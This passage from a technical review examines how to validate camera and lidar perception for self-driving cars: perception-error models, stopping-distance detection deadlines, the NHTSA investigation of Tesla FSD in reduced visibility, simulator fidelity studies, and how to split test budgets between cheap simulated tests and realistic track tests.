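The test is reasonably strict because the training filters and the validation weather came from different noise models. But part of the improvement may not be due to the noise, since both networks also trained on new scenes or roads, both improved in clear conditions, and neither was compared with a copy retrained on the same material without corruption. The fog was also synthetic in both training, which used a picture-wide filter, and testing, which used simulated fog.

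### Injecting detector errors into the planner

Closed-loop tests with images take a lot of computation because a computer has to render, corrupt and process every frame. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) skip the images and give the planner a list of objects with realistic mistakes. The group, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, trained a neural network to imitate a particular detector's errors. This perception error model takes the true objects and a map, and returns a list the detector might have produced, with missed objects, false alarms and wrong positions or speeds.

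It learns from the detector's outputs on labelled recordings. For each object, it describes the possible errors by a set of hidden variables z, each with a mean μ and a spread σ. Setting every variable to its mean gives a typical error pattern. To find dangerous ones, a search program adjusts the variables so that the planned path passes closer to another road user, within the limits

μ − κσ ≤ z ≤ μ + κσ

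A larger κ allows less likely errors. A penalty also discourages unlikely combinations.

Earlier error models treated each object separately, so they couldn't reproduce patterns such as two boxes for one car. EMPERROR matched the detectors' precision 15% to 32% more closely than the best of these models. It processes about 190 scenes a second on an old graphics processor, without rendering or an image network.

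The researchers imitated three camera detectors and tested a planner that had learned from human driving. The table gives the share of nuScenes scenes in which the path planned for the next three seconds hit something.

| Detector | Real detector output | Typical imitated errors | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
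| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

The first two columns agree well, so the imitation is good enough to reproduce the planner's average collision rate. The paper's headline increase of 85% is the rise in BEVFormer's collision rate from 3.36% to 6.20%, or about one extra collision in every 35 scenes. Many of the added collisions came from sudden braking or from accelerating in stationary traffic.

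In successful attacks, the errors were no larger overall than the real detector's, which supports calling them plausible. This result doesn't show how often such errors occur, because the search picks the most harmful combination. The test is also open-loop. The car never drives the planned path, so it can't correct a bad plan half a second later, and the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever it does. Sadeghi and colleagues let the car drive, but the other vehicles still followed fixed paths.

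### What is lost without the sensor

An error model can't connect a failure to its physical cause. EMPERROR takes the objects and the map as inputs, but not the thickness of the fog or the dirt on the lens. An engineer can use it to learn that the planner brakes dangerously when a car appears two metres too close, but not what haze would make the detector misplace the car.

The error model also reproduces only the kinds of error in its training data. If the detector always finds pedestrians in the recordings but misses them under slight blur, the model has no examples of those misses. A team could run the detector on blurred and hazy copies of the recordings and train a separate error model on each set of outputs. Each model would represent the detector's errors under a known type and severity of corruption, though the team would have to repeat the image processing whenever the detector changed.

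Finally, the method needs a planner that accepts a list of objects. DAVE-2 has no such list, so the only way to test it is with pictures.

### A deadline for each detection

A simpler way to judge whether a miss matters is to ask whether the car detects the object in time to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, proposed such a criterion at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For a speed s in kilometres per hour, a reaction time r in seconds and a road friction f, the stopping distance in metres is

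d = s r / 3.6 + s² / (250 f)

At 48.3 km/h (30 mph) with a one-second reaction time, a car needs 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). In the test, the average confidence of five detectors in a stop sign must reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance of the sign, and must stay at or above that level as the car approaches.

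The researchers ran 972 simulated approaches in CARLA, one for each combination of four degrees of obstruction and three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction. Another 1,056 approaches used harsher weather and more obstacles. Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun had the strongest effects. In all eight approaches that the researchers describe in detail, the average confidence was still below 0.75 at the stopping distance, and in some it rose and then dropped again closer to the sign. The table shows four of these eight and one of two drives with a real car.

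| Conditions | Confidence at the stopping distance | Distance at which it stays above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.6 m |
| Heavy rain and fog, low sun, tree in the way | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Thick fog, low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Real car at 40 km/h, person in front of the sign | 0 | 13 m |

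In the first case, the detectors do not detect the sign confidently until the car is 13.6 metres away. With a one-second reaction time, the car travels 13.4 metres before it starts to brake, so it passes the sign at almost full speed. A score computed on recorded frames would still count the frames from those last 13.6 metres as correct detections.

The real car needed about 20 metres to stop, and none of the five detectors detected the sign at that distance. Disagreement between networks can warn of a problem, but not when they all miss the same object. Hologram's comparison has the same limitation. In a second real approach, at about 16 km/h, confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and then recovered. A planner might have released the brakes during that drop.

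The deadline is a useful addition to recall because it ties each detection to speed and road surface. But the researchers kept the dry-road distance of about 25.6 metres even in simulated rain, which made the deadline too lenient there. The confidence rule is strict, because if one of the five detectors misses the sign, the other four must average a confidence of 0.94. The researchers also published individual cases instead of the number of approaches that failed, so readers cannot compare the risk in fog with the risk from an ambulance.

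The simulated car kept a constant speed whatever the detectors found, so the test amounts to running them on recorded frames and checking whether they detect objects by a deadline. CARLA's simplified weather and lack of motion blur also limit what the test can show. The failures in clear weather involved an ambulance in front of a sign, which isn't a sensor defect, so fixing them would require better detectors or a map rather than a cleaner lens.

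### Crashes in reduced visibility

The main field evidence comes from an investigation by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility, it began examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that a human driver must supervise. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of the software that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver in time (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents, one of them fatal, and six more crashes under review. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system gave no warning of impaired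 visibility until immediately before impact, and either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA asked Tesla for more data on 2 July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), and the investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall but isn't a finding of a defect. The crashes are good evidence that tests should include glare and airborne dust, which the standard fifteen corruptions leave out, and should check whether the car detects that its view is poor. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the regulator suspects that Tesla's data missed some crashes, and the published documents don't give the distance driven safely in similar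 conditions.

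## Realistic simulators in training and in validation

A simulator such as CARLA places every object in its simulated streets, so the data need no manual labeling. But a simulator can be good enough for training a perception network without being good enough for validating one. A team that trains on simulated data can still test the network on real recordings, and can drop the simulated data if they didn't help. When a team validates in a simulator, the simulated data replace the real recordings, so any error in them directly affects the validation result.

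Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways a simulated test can give the wrong result. If the simulated world is easier than the real one, a system passes despite failures that would appear on the road, which gives false confidence. If the simulator has faults, the system fails for reasons that don't exist on the road, and engineers waste time on false alarms.

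### Training on CARLA's event camera

An ordinary camera records whole frames at fixed intervals. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and reports an event when its brightness changes by more than a set amount. If L is the natural logarithm of the brightness, the condition is

L(t) − L(t − δt) = p C

where C is the threshold and p is +1 for brighter and −1 for darker. With C = 0.3, for example, the brightness has to rise by 35% or fall by 26%. A parked car in steady light therefore produces no events.

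CARLA includes a simulated event camera that compares successive rendered frames. Tan, B N and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, tested whether detectors trained on its output work on real recordings. They ran the simulator at 30 frames a second, at which a car travelling at 50 km/h moves almost half a metre between frames. A real event camera times each change to the microsecond, and its output contains noise. The researchers list unrealistic noise and overly regular timing among the differences future work should address.

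Their cameras were fixed above the traffic at road junctions, so the results apply only indirectly to a camera on a car. They trained seven copies of a detector to find vehicles and pedestrians, each on about 2,300 seconds of recordings. They trained the first copy only on CARLA data, and for each further copy they replaced another seventh of that data with real recordings. The development set in the last column, which the researchers call the validation set, was 53% real and 47% simulated.

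| Real share of training data | mAP, day and night test | mAP, night test | mAP, development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 18.3 |
| 14% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| 29% | 10.3 | 7.1 | 30.5 |
| 43% | 10.6 | 8.3 | 31.7 |
| 57% | 12.2 | 12.2 | 31.2 |
| 71% | 13.0 | 12.2 | 33.2 |
| 86% | 15.7 | 12.6 | 12.2 |

On the day and night test, the score rose almost linearly, by about 1.9 points for each added seventh of real data. The researchers mostly describe the test recordings as fully real, but in one passage they give the simulated share as 47%. The first description is more plausible, because the detector trained only on CARLA data scored 18.3 on the half-simulated development set and 4.3 on the test.

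These results show that a second of real recording is more useful for training than a second of CARLA data. They don't establish whether the CARLA data helped, because every step added real data and removed simulated data at the same time. Comparing a detector trained on, say, the 300 seconds of real data alone with the one that also had 2,000 seconds from CARLA would have separated the two effects.

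The last column shows the risk of judging detectors with simulated data. The detector with 86% real data scored lowest on the development set, although it was the best on the real recordings. A team that chose by the development set would have picked the detector with 71% real data, which scored 2.7 points lower on the real recordings. The other six detectors ranked in nearly the same order on both sets. Perhaps the detector with 86% real data had too little CARLA data to learn what objects look like in CARLA, a weakness that doesn't matter outside the simulator. But each detector was trained only once, so chance may also have played a part.

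### Adding rare objects to real streets

Other teams use recordings of real streets and simulate only the objects missing from them. *SynthDrive* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches driving recordings and the web for pictures matching a written description, such as "portable traffic lights". From a single picture, it generates views of the object from other sides and builds a three-dimensional model. It then places the model on the road in a real recording, away from other road users, and matches the lighting and colours to the scene. Most of the researchers work at Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company that makes driving chips and software.

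A model takes about 30 seconds to build on one graphics processor. A two-minute video with inserted objects takes 20 minutes, or 0.8 seconds per frame.

The researchers added such scenes to the nuScenes training data and trained BEVFormer, a camera detector. They report that adding 20% raised mAP by 2.1 points. Their table shows the same gain, from 32.9 to 35.0, for adding 50%, so the scenes beyond the first 20% seem not to have improved mAP further. The overall nuScenes score, which also counts errors in position, size and speed, rose by 1.7 points with 20% and by only 0.9 with 50%.

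The table below shows the AP for each class. The last two rows are from a different detector and the company's own recordings, with about one synthetic object for every five real ones.

| Object | Synthetic data added | Real data only | Real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 50% | 36.1 | 40.5 |
| Traffic cone | 50% | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| Construction vehicle | 50% | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| A-frame sign | 20% | 24.3 | 27.4 |
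| Warning tripod | 20% | 72.4 | 76.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method helps most with rare objects. The results for motorcycles, signs and tripods support this, but construction vehicles, the class with the lowest score, didn't improve. The average doesn't support it either. nuScenes averages mAP over ten classes, so the first three rows account for only about 0.5 of the 2.1 points. The other seven classes must have gained an average of 2.3 points each, more than cones and construction vehicles did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from inserted cars or from more training data. The researchers also don't report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance.

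Even so, the result is more encouraging than CARLA's. The experiment added synthetic data without removing any real data, and most pixels in each synthetic frame came from a real camera.

### Why flawed data can improve a network

A simple estimate shows how a biased source can help. Suppose a team wants to know the average length of a rare type of vehicle, and individual vehicles vary with a standard deviation of 100 centimetres. With 25 real examples, the typical error of the average is 100/√25, or 20 centimetres. A simulator supplies unlimited examples, but its vehicles are 30 centimetres too long on average. If the team gives the simulated average a weight w and the real one 1 − w, the typical error is

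error = √((1 − w)² · 20² + w² · 30²)

The real data alone (w = 0) give an error of 20 centimetres, and the simulated data alone (w = 1) give an error of 30. With w = 0.31, the error falls to 17, so adding the less accurate simulated data improves the estimate. This happens because the chance error of a small real sample and the constant error of the simulator are unrelated, and averaging reduces both.

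The benefit disappears when real data are plentiful. With 2,500 real examples the error is 2 centimetres, and giving the simulated data the same weight of 0.31 would raise it to 9 centimetres. This fits the pattern that classes with few real examples gain most, although a class may gain nothing if it is simulated badly enough.

If simulated motorcycles are too shiny and real ones aren't, a neural network trained on both can't treat shininess as a reliable sign of a motorcycle and has to rely more on shape. Training on restyled photographs, described earlier, works in a similar way. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this approach diversification. They cite an experiment in which simulated pictures of military vehicles improved a detector that had only a few real pictures to learn from. More varied simulated pictures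 improved it further.

In validation, no real examples balance the simulated vehicles, so the weight w is 1 and the error stays at 30 centimetres however many simulated vehicles the team measures. A million simulated test drives can likewise give a very precise but wrong failure rate. The score is even less reliable if the network has also trained on data from the same simulator, for the same reason that a team holds out families of corruption.

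### The same output for a different reason

Before using a simulator to validate a network, a team needs evidence that the network behaves the same way on simulated and real data. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines several levels of agreement. A synthetic image has input fidelity if its pixels are close enough to those of a real image of the same scene. It has output fidelity if the network's outputs for the two images are close enough. A photorealistic image can have input fidelity without output fidelity, because a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the output.

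A synthetic picture can also pass both tests even though the network relies on different features in it than in the real picture. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that steers 20 degrees to the left in both versions of a scene, but reacts to a pedestrian in the real picture and to a road sign in the synthetic one. Moving the pedestrian in the simulator might then not change the steering, although it would on the road. The researchers use the term decisive-feature fidelity for agreement between the features that determine the network's output in the two pictures.

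A follow-up paper, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on pairs of real and synthetic images. The real images are frames from KITTI. The synthetic ones are from Virtual KITTI 2, which contains computer-generated copies of several KITTI drives. The camera follows the same path frame by frame in each copy, so frame 150 of a real drive has a synthetic counterpart that shows the same road from the same viewpoint.

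The researchers used the Virtual KITTI frames to train ten image generators, which are add-ons to the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL. Each generator receives a label map of the scene and draws a picture that should resemble the Virtual KITTI frame. They then ran the perception networks on 96 pairs from three drives, each consisting of a real KITTI frame and the generated picture. They didn't test the Virtual KITTI frames themselves.

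### Computing a decisive map

To find out which parts of a picture x determine the output, a program searches for a small change that would alter it. It looks for an altered picture x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

J = (s(x′) − s*)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

Here s is a single number summarising the output, such as the steering value or the average probability of "lane line" over the picture. The target s* is 0.1 above or below the original value. The second term penalises large changes to the pixels, and the third, total variation, penalises speckled pictures.

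The program lowers J in 60 or 80 small steps. It keeps the version with the smallest change among those that shift the output by at least 0.08. The decisive map M is the size of that change at each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels. High values mark where the picture had to change to shift the output.

The program repeats the search for the synthetic twin, reduces both maps to a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and takes the mean squared difference:

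D = (1/256) Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)²

On a simplified grid of four cells, suppose the real map is (0.04, 0, 0, 0). If the synthetic map is (0, 0.04, 0, 0), the network relies on a different place and D is 0.0008. If it is (0.08, 0, 0, 0), the network relies on the same place but the search had to change it twice as much, and D is 0.0004. D therefore reflects changes in both place and strength. Safaei and colleagues repeated their analysis with a version of D that counts only place, and the main result hardly changed.

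### Ten generators and three outputs

The researchers tested three outputs: a small network's steering value, and the drivable area and lane lines marked by a second network, YOLOP. They count these as three systems, although the last two share most of YOLOP. None of the three outputs marks pedestrians or vehicles, so the study doesn't measure whether a detector finds a person for the same reason in both pictures.

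For each output, the table gives the rank correlation between output agreement and the distance D. If similar outputs meant similar evidence, the correlation would be close to −1. The last column covers 60 pairs from two drives that the generators hadn't trained on.

| Output | Average agreement, 0 to 1 | Correlation with D | 95% interval | New drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.32 | +0.22 | 0.10 to 0.34 | −0.07 |
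| Drivable area | 0.45 | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.02 | −0.02 |

The correlations are weak, and their signs differ. For steering, pairs with closer outputs had slightly more different maps. Image similarity was no better a predictor in most cases. On the new drives, a standard measure of it had a correlation with D close to zero for steering and lane lines, but −0.41 for the drivable area. This measure compares the generated picture with the Virtual KITTI frame, not with the real photograph, so it doesn't directly measure how realistic the picture looks.

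The researchers also counted pairs that ranked high for looks and output agreement but had very different maps. They found 426 among 2,880 combinations of picture and output, or 14.8%. If the two rankings were unrelated, the share would be 13.5%.

"High" is relative here, because most of the generated pictures match their real counterparts poorly. The average agreement for the drivable area is an overlap (IoU) of only 0.45. A team would reject such a picture with an ordinary output check before comparing decisive maps. Some pairs do agree closely, including one with a steering agreement of 0.94 and visibly different maps. But it remains unclear how often maps differ despite close agreement when a simulator's outputs usually match those on real data, and anyone choosing a simulator for validation would consider only that kind.

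### How far to trust the distance

A weak correlation can also mean that the distance is a noisy measure. The researchers checked this with a second method of finding the decisive pixels, based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The distances from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.87 for the drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. For steering and lane lines, D depends so much on the method that its weak correlation with output agreement proves little. The drivable area gives the best evidence for the main finding, since the two methods agree there and both show only a weak correlation with output agreement.

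A separate experiment shows that the maps can reveal when a network steers for the wrong reason. The researchers put a small patch in the top left corner of each picture and retrained two copies of the steering network. For the first copy, the brightness of the patch indicated the correct steering value and the road did not. For the second, the patch was meaningless. They then tested both copies on 60 new frames in which the patch encoded the original network's prediction.

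Both copies had the same agreement with the original network, 0.66, so they couldn't be distinguished by their outputs alone. But the first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, while the second copy's map put only 0.7 times as much. The first copy was also about twice as far from the original as the second, measured by the distance D.

This is good evidence for the steering network, but a similar experiment with YOLOP didn't work. The test also compares different networks on the same picture, whereas a simulator check compares the same network on different pictures. When the researchers tried to plant a misleading cue in the synthetic picture instead, the distance didn't clearly change. They attribute this to the simplified search they used for that attempt, and have yet to repeat it with the full search.

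### Tuning the generator to match

If the distance measures something useful, a team could use it to improve the simulator. The 2025 paper reported such an improvement, using a small program that adjusted a generator's settings to bring the decisive maps closer together. The maps moved closer without any loss in output agreement.

The 2026 study didn't reproduce the gain. Of its ten generators, one was trained only to match the target pictures, three were tuned for output agreement, three to reduce D, and three with a version of D that groups the evidence by object class. None of the tuned generators produced significantly closer maps than the untuned one. With 96 pairs, though, the study could have missed a small effect.

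All three generators tuned for the steering network produced badly distorted streets, with average pixel errors around 0.28, compared with 0.09 for the untuned generator. Yet the one with the largest pixel error had the best output agreement for the drivable area among all ten generators, at 0.58. A network can give similar outputs on a picture that no person would accept as a copy of the scene.

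Safaei and colleagues can't say why the earlier success didn't carry over, because two things changed at once. In 2026 the program retrained the generator's weights instead of adjusting only a few settings, as it had in 2025, and the researchers selected pairs more strictly. They propose testing the 2025 adjustment method on the new pairs to find out which change mattered.

The version that groups evidence by class may be more useful to engineers than the single distance, because it shows them where to start looking in the simulator. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) averages the decisive map over all the cells that show the same kind of object, such as road, building or sky. The steering network relied more on terrain, walls and sky in the synthetic frames than in the real ones, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. The figures for people and traffic lights are unreliable,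 however, because these small objects cover only a few cells of the grid.

The check takes about a second per map on a graphics processor, and comparing all 96 pairs took about 50 minutes. The researchers recommend it as a filter after the usual checks of looks and outputs. A large distance is a reason to inspect a scene by hand, but a small one doesn't show that the simulator is safe to rely on. Their claims cover only single pictures from one camera, the 96 pairs and the networks they tested, not video or driving. The study is a preprint, and a Siemens company helped fund it.

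The method also needs a matching real scene for every synthetic one. Safaei and colleagues note that an exact match isn't the aim when a team deliberately moves a pedestrian or adds a hazard. Simulators are most useful for these tests, since nobody wants to stage them on a real street. A team can check ordinary scenes and hope that the agreement extends to dangerous ones, but the check doesn't establish that it does.

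### What a simulated lidar has to reproduce

*Towards Zero Domain Gap*, a study from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, examines which physical effects matter in lidar simulation. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023) built simulated twins of recorded drives, with the same map and every road user in the same place. They ran the same driving software on the real and simulated scans and compared the detected objects, predicted movements and planned path.

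Their basic simulator works like many others. It sends out each laser pulse as a straight line, stops at the first surface and records a point there. A real pulse comes back with a power of

P = P₀ D² η σ / (4π R⁴ β²)

where P₀ is the power sent out, D the width of the receiver, η the share that survives losses in the air and the sensor, R the distance and β the width of the beam. The effective area of the target, σ, depends on its size, material and angle. For a target smaller than the beam, twice the distance leaves a sixteenth of the power, which the sensor may miss. Three years earlier, *LiDARsim* (2020), whose first author also led this study, had already criticised simulators that leave out the material and the angle of the surface.

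The researchers corrected one kind of error at a time, in several cases by copying points from the real scan into the simulated one.

| Effect | Typical cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing points | Dark or steeply angled surfaces | Delete simulated points that have no real counterpart |
| Several echoes | A pulse passes partly through leaves or glass | Add the extra echoes from the real scan |
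| Stray points | Indirect reflections, exhaust, fog | Add real points that have no simulated counterpart |
| Wrong distances | Thin objects, inaccurate 3D models | Replace the simulated distance with the real one |
| Motion blur | Vehicles move during a scan | Move each vehicle along its path while the beam turns |

They found that motion blur, extra echoes, the reflectivity of materials and the exact shape of other road users matter most. In one example, the simulator left out the extra echoes from a truck, the detector missed the truck, and the software planned an unsafe path that it did not plan when given the real scan.

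Motion blur is large compared with the range errors discussed earlier. A spinning lidar takes about 100 milliseconds for a full turn. A car 4.5 metres long that passes 10 metres to the side fills about 25 degrees of that turn, so the beam takes 7 milliseconds to sweep across it. At 30 metres per second, the car moves 21 centimetres in that time and appears that much longer or shorter, depending on its direction. This is ten times the 2-centimetre shift that made some detectors lose obstacles. The software can correct for the movement of its own car, but not for that of other vehicles, because each one moves differently. A simulator that freezes the scene during each scan therefore tests the detector on shapes without this distortion.

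Copying points from the real scan shows which effects a simulator needs, but not how to generate them in a scene that nobody has recorded. A team still has to model the echoes from a hedge or the gloss of a car's paint, and other driving software may need a different level of detail.

Manivasagam and colleagues also found that detection precision and recall poorly predict how much the planned path will differ between the simulated and the real scan. A detector can get the same average score on simulated scans as on real ones and still miss the one simulated truck that should have changed the plan. Most research doesn't check both perception and driving. Of the 235 studies of the reality gap that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 report more than one of these types of result: sensor or perception data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

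## Combining many cheap tests with a few realistic ones

Filters and simulators leave out effects that matter on the road, and realistic tests cost too much to repeat thousands of times, so most teams use both kinds of test. How they should divide a fixed budget depends on whether they want to find faults or estimate how often the system fails.

### Screening first, realistic tests second

In staged testing, a cheap test screens many cases and a realistic test checks the ones it flags. The teaching text on RoboticLab describes using a simple simulator to run many scenarios and find where safety margins shrink, then a detailed simulator to replay the most important scenarios, and then track tests. Corruption filters can do the first step on recorded drives, with or without labels.

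Suppose a team has 100,000 recorded clips that each show a pedestrian. Running the network on a hazy copy costs one cent per clip, while restaging the scene on a track, with a mannequin in artificial fog, costs $100. Restaging every clip would cost $10 million. Instead, the team screens all the hazy copies for $1,000, which flags 1,000 clips, and restages 400 of those for $40,000. If the network fails in 30% of the restaged scenes, the team has found 120 faults for about $340 each.

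Testing in this order misses failures that appear only under realistic conditions. As in the orchard example, a uniform haze filter can leave a pale jacket far too visible against a distant hillside. The network detects the person in the filtered clip, so the program doesn't flag the clip and nobody restages the scene. Screening more clips with the same filter wouldn't reveal the failure.

The remedy is to also run the realistic test on a random sample of the unflagged clips. Here the team splits its 400 track tests equally between flagged and unflagged clips.

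| Group | Clips | Track tests | Failures on the track | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 200 | 4 | 1,980 |

The filter worked well as a search, since failures were 15 times as common among the flagged clips. But about 87% of the failures were in clips it didn't flag. A team that restaged only flagged clips would have found 120 faults instead of 64 but missed the other 1,980.

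The estimate for the unflagged clips is rough, because with four failures in 200 tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, or 500 to 5,000 clips. Even if all 200 had passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.5%, or almost 1,500 clips. The sample is more useful for revealing a kind of failure that the filter misses. After seeing four people in pale jackets disappear, an engineer would replace the uniform filter with a depth-aware one and screen every clip again.

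Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, argue that realistic tests should check the assumptions and simplifications of the cheaper tests, not merely repeat a sample of them. Using a uniform haze filter, for example, means assuming that distance doesn't matter. A team can test that assumption in a few track runs by placing identical mannequins at 20 and 80 metres in fog, whereas a random sample might need hundreds of runs to include enough distant people. Random sampling is still necessary to test assumptions that nobody has noticed.

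They also recommend building observation points into the software so testers can check that a vehicle passes a test for the right reason. A car might stop in front of a mannequin in fog because it detected the mannequin, or because it mistook the edge of the fog for a wall. Without access to the list of detected objects, the tester would count both as a pass.

### Correcting the realistic average with cheap results

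Results from many cheap tests can make an estimate from a few realistic ones more precise. For example, a team might want to know the average distance at which its network first detects a pedestrian in fog. It runs N random cases through a cheap simulation and n of those same cases on the track. F is the track result for a case, and G is the simulated result.

On the track, the average over n = 100 cases is 42 metres. In the simulation, the same 100 cases average 50 metres and all N = 10,000 cases average 48. The 100 cases were therefore slightly easier than usual, by about two metres according to the simulation, so the track average is probably also a little too high. The team corrects it:

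estimate = F̄ₙ − β (Ḡₙ − Ḡ_N)

The bars denote averages, and β sets how much of the simulated difference to subtract. With β = 0.9, the estimate is 42 − 0.9 × (50 − 48), or 40.2 metres. Both simulated averages are about eight metres too high, but this doesn't bias the estimate because subtracting one from the other cancels the error. Statisticians call G a control variate.

To find the best β, let s be the standard deviation of F from case to case, g that of G, and r the correlation between them. The track average alone has a variance of s²/n. The difference between the two simulated averages has a variance of

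(g²/n)(1 − n/N)

The factor in brackets appears because the n cases are among the N. If n equals N, the two averages are identical and there is nothing to correct. The covariance between the track average and the simulated difference contains the same factor:

(r s g/n)(1 − n/N)

The variance of F̄ − βD, where D is the simulated difference, is the variance of F̄, minus 2β times the covariance, plus β² times the variance of D. This gives

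variance = (1/n) [s² − (2β r s g − β² g²)(1 − n/N)]

The expression is smallest when β = r s/g, and then

variance = (s²/n) [1 − r² (1 − n/N)]

The table uses n = 100, N = 10,000 and s = 10 metres. The last column shows how many track tests would give the same precision without simulation.

| Correlation r | Variance, compared with track tests alone | Standard error | Equivalent track tests |
|---|---|---|---|
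| 0 | 100% | 1.00 m | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.87 m | 133 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.45 m | 505 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 0.17 m | about 3,400 |

Ten thousand simulated runs reduce the variance as much as 405 more track tests would if the correlation r is 0.9, but only as much as 33 more if r is 0.5. Running more simulations helps little, because even an unlimited number can't lower the variance below 1 − r² of its original value, which is 19% for r = 0.9.

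The benefit also depends on β. If F and G vary equally, a team that subtracts the whole simulated difference (β = 1) gets almost the full benefit at r = 0.9 and none at r = 0.5. At r = 0.2, the correction makes the variance about 60% larger than with the track tests alone.

### Correlation between cases, not between networks

The formula's r measures how well the cheap test predicts one network's realistic results on individual cases. The correlations between synthetic and real weather scores reported earlier compare averages across many networks, so a team can't use Agnihotri's 0.759 as r. In the mannequin example, the synthetic test ranked the networks perfectly, but each network's misses in synthetic and real fog overlapped only as much as expected by chance. Across mannequins r is therefore zero, and the synthetic test doesn't make the estimate of any one network's miss rate more precise.

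If the cheap and the realistic test have the same miss rate p, and a share q of the realistic misses also occur in the cheap test, then

r = (q − p) / (1 − p)

At a miss rate of 1%, r is about 0.5 if half of the misses coincide, and it reaches 0.9 only if about nine in ten do. A sample of 100 track tests would contain one miss on average, which is too few to measure r. The method therefore works best for results that differ in nearly every test, such as detection distance or closest approach, but these only indirectly show how often the network misses someone.

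### Dividing the budget

The variance formula also shows how to split the money. Rearranged, it is

variance = s² [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

If a realistic test costs C and a cheap one c, the variance for a fixed total cost is lowest when

N/n = (r / √(1 − r²)) × √(C/c)

The table applies this to a budget of $10,000, with realistic tests at $100 each. The last column compares the variance with what it would be if the whole budget were spent on 100 realistic tests.

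| Cost of a cheap test | Correlation r | Realistic tests | Cheap tests | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.9 | 94 | 6,100 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 0.5 | 98 | 1,800 | 78% |
| $5 | 0.9 | 68 | 630 | 41% |
| $5 | 0.5 | 89 | 230 | 96% |

Most of the money goes to realistic tests in every row. When a cheap test costs ten cents, the team should spend at most 6% of the budget on cheap tests. In the last row, the cheap test costs a twentieth as much as the realistic one and predicts its result only moderately well, so the 4% improvement wouldn't justify the effort of building the simulation.

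The calculation assumes that the team knows r in advance. In practice, the team would run perhaps 30 cases both ways, estimate r and then decide. With so few cases, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

### Results from cars and a robot dog

In *Sim2Val* (2025), Luo, Yang and colleagues, mostly from NVIDIA, applied control variates to driving. The same driving software controlled the car in real drives and in a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes and can show them from new viewpoints. The table also includes their experiment comparing a four-legged robot's actual speed with its commanded speed.

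| Measure | Correlation | Runs in both | Extra simulated runs | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to another vehicle, junctions | 0.995 | 138 | 781 | 83% |
| Distance from lane centre, junctions | above 0.9 | 138 | 781 | 82% |
| Closest distance to another vehicle, bends | above 0.9 | 75 | 423 | 70% |
| Speed error of the robot | 0.07 | 200 | 400 | 0.3% |

In the first row, a team without the simulator would need 807 real drives to match the precision of 138 real drives with it. This reduction is close to the limit for this number of simulated runs. Real drives make up 15% of all the runs, so by the formula the reduction can't exceed 85%, even with a perfect correlation.

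Such a high correlation probably depends on the measure. The closest distance to another vehicle depends largely on the other vehicles' positions, which the simulator copies from the recording. Whether a network misses a pedestrian depends on the pixels, which are harder to reproduce. The correlation for missed detections, which Luo and colleagues didn't test, could therefore be much lower.

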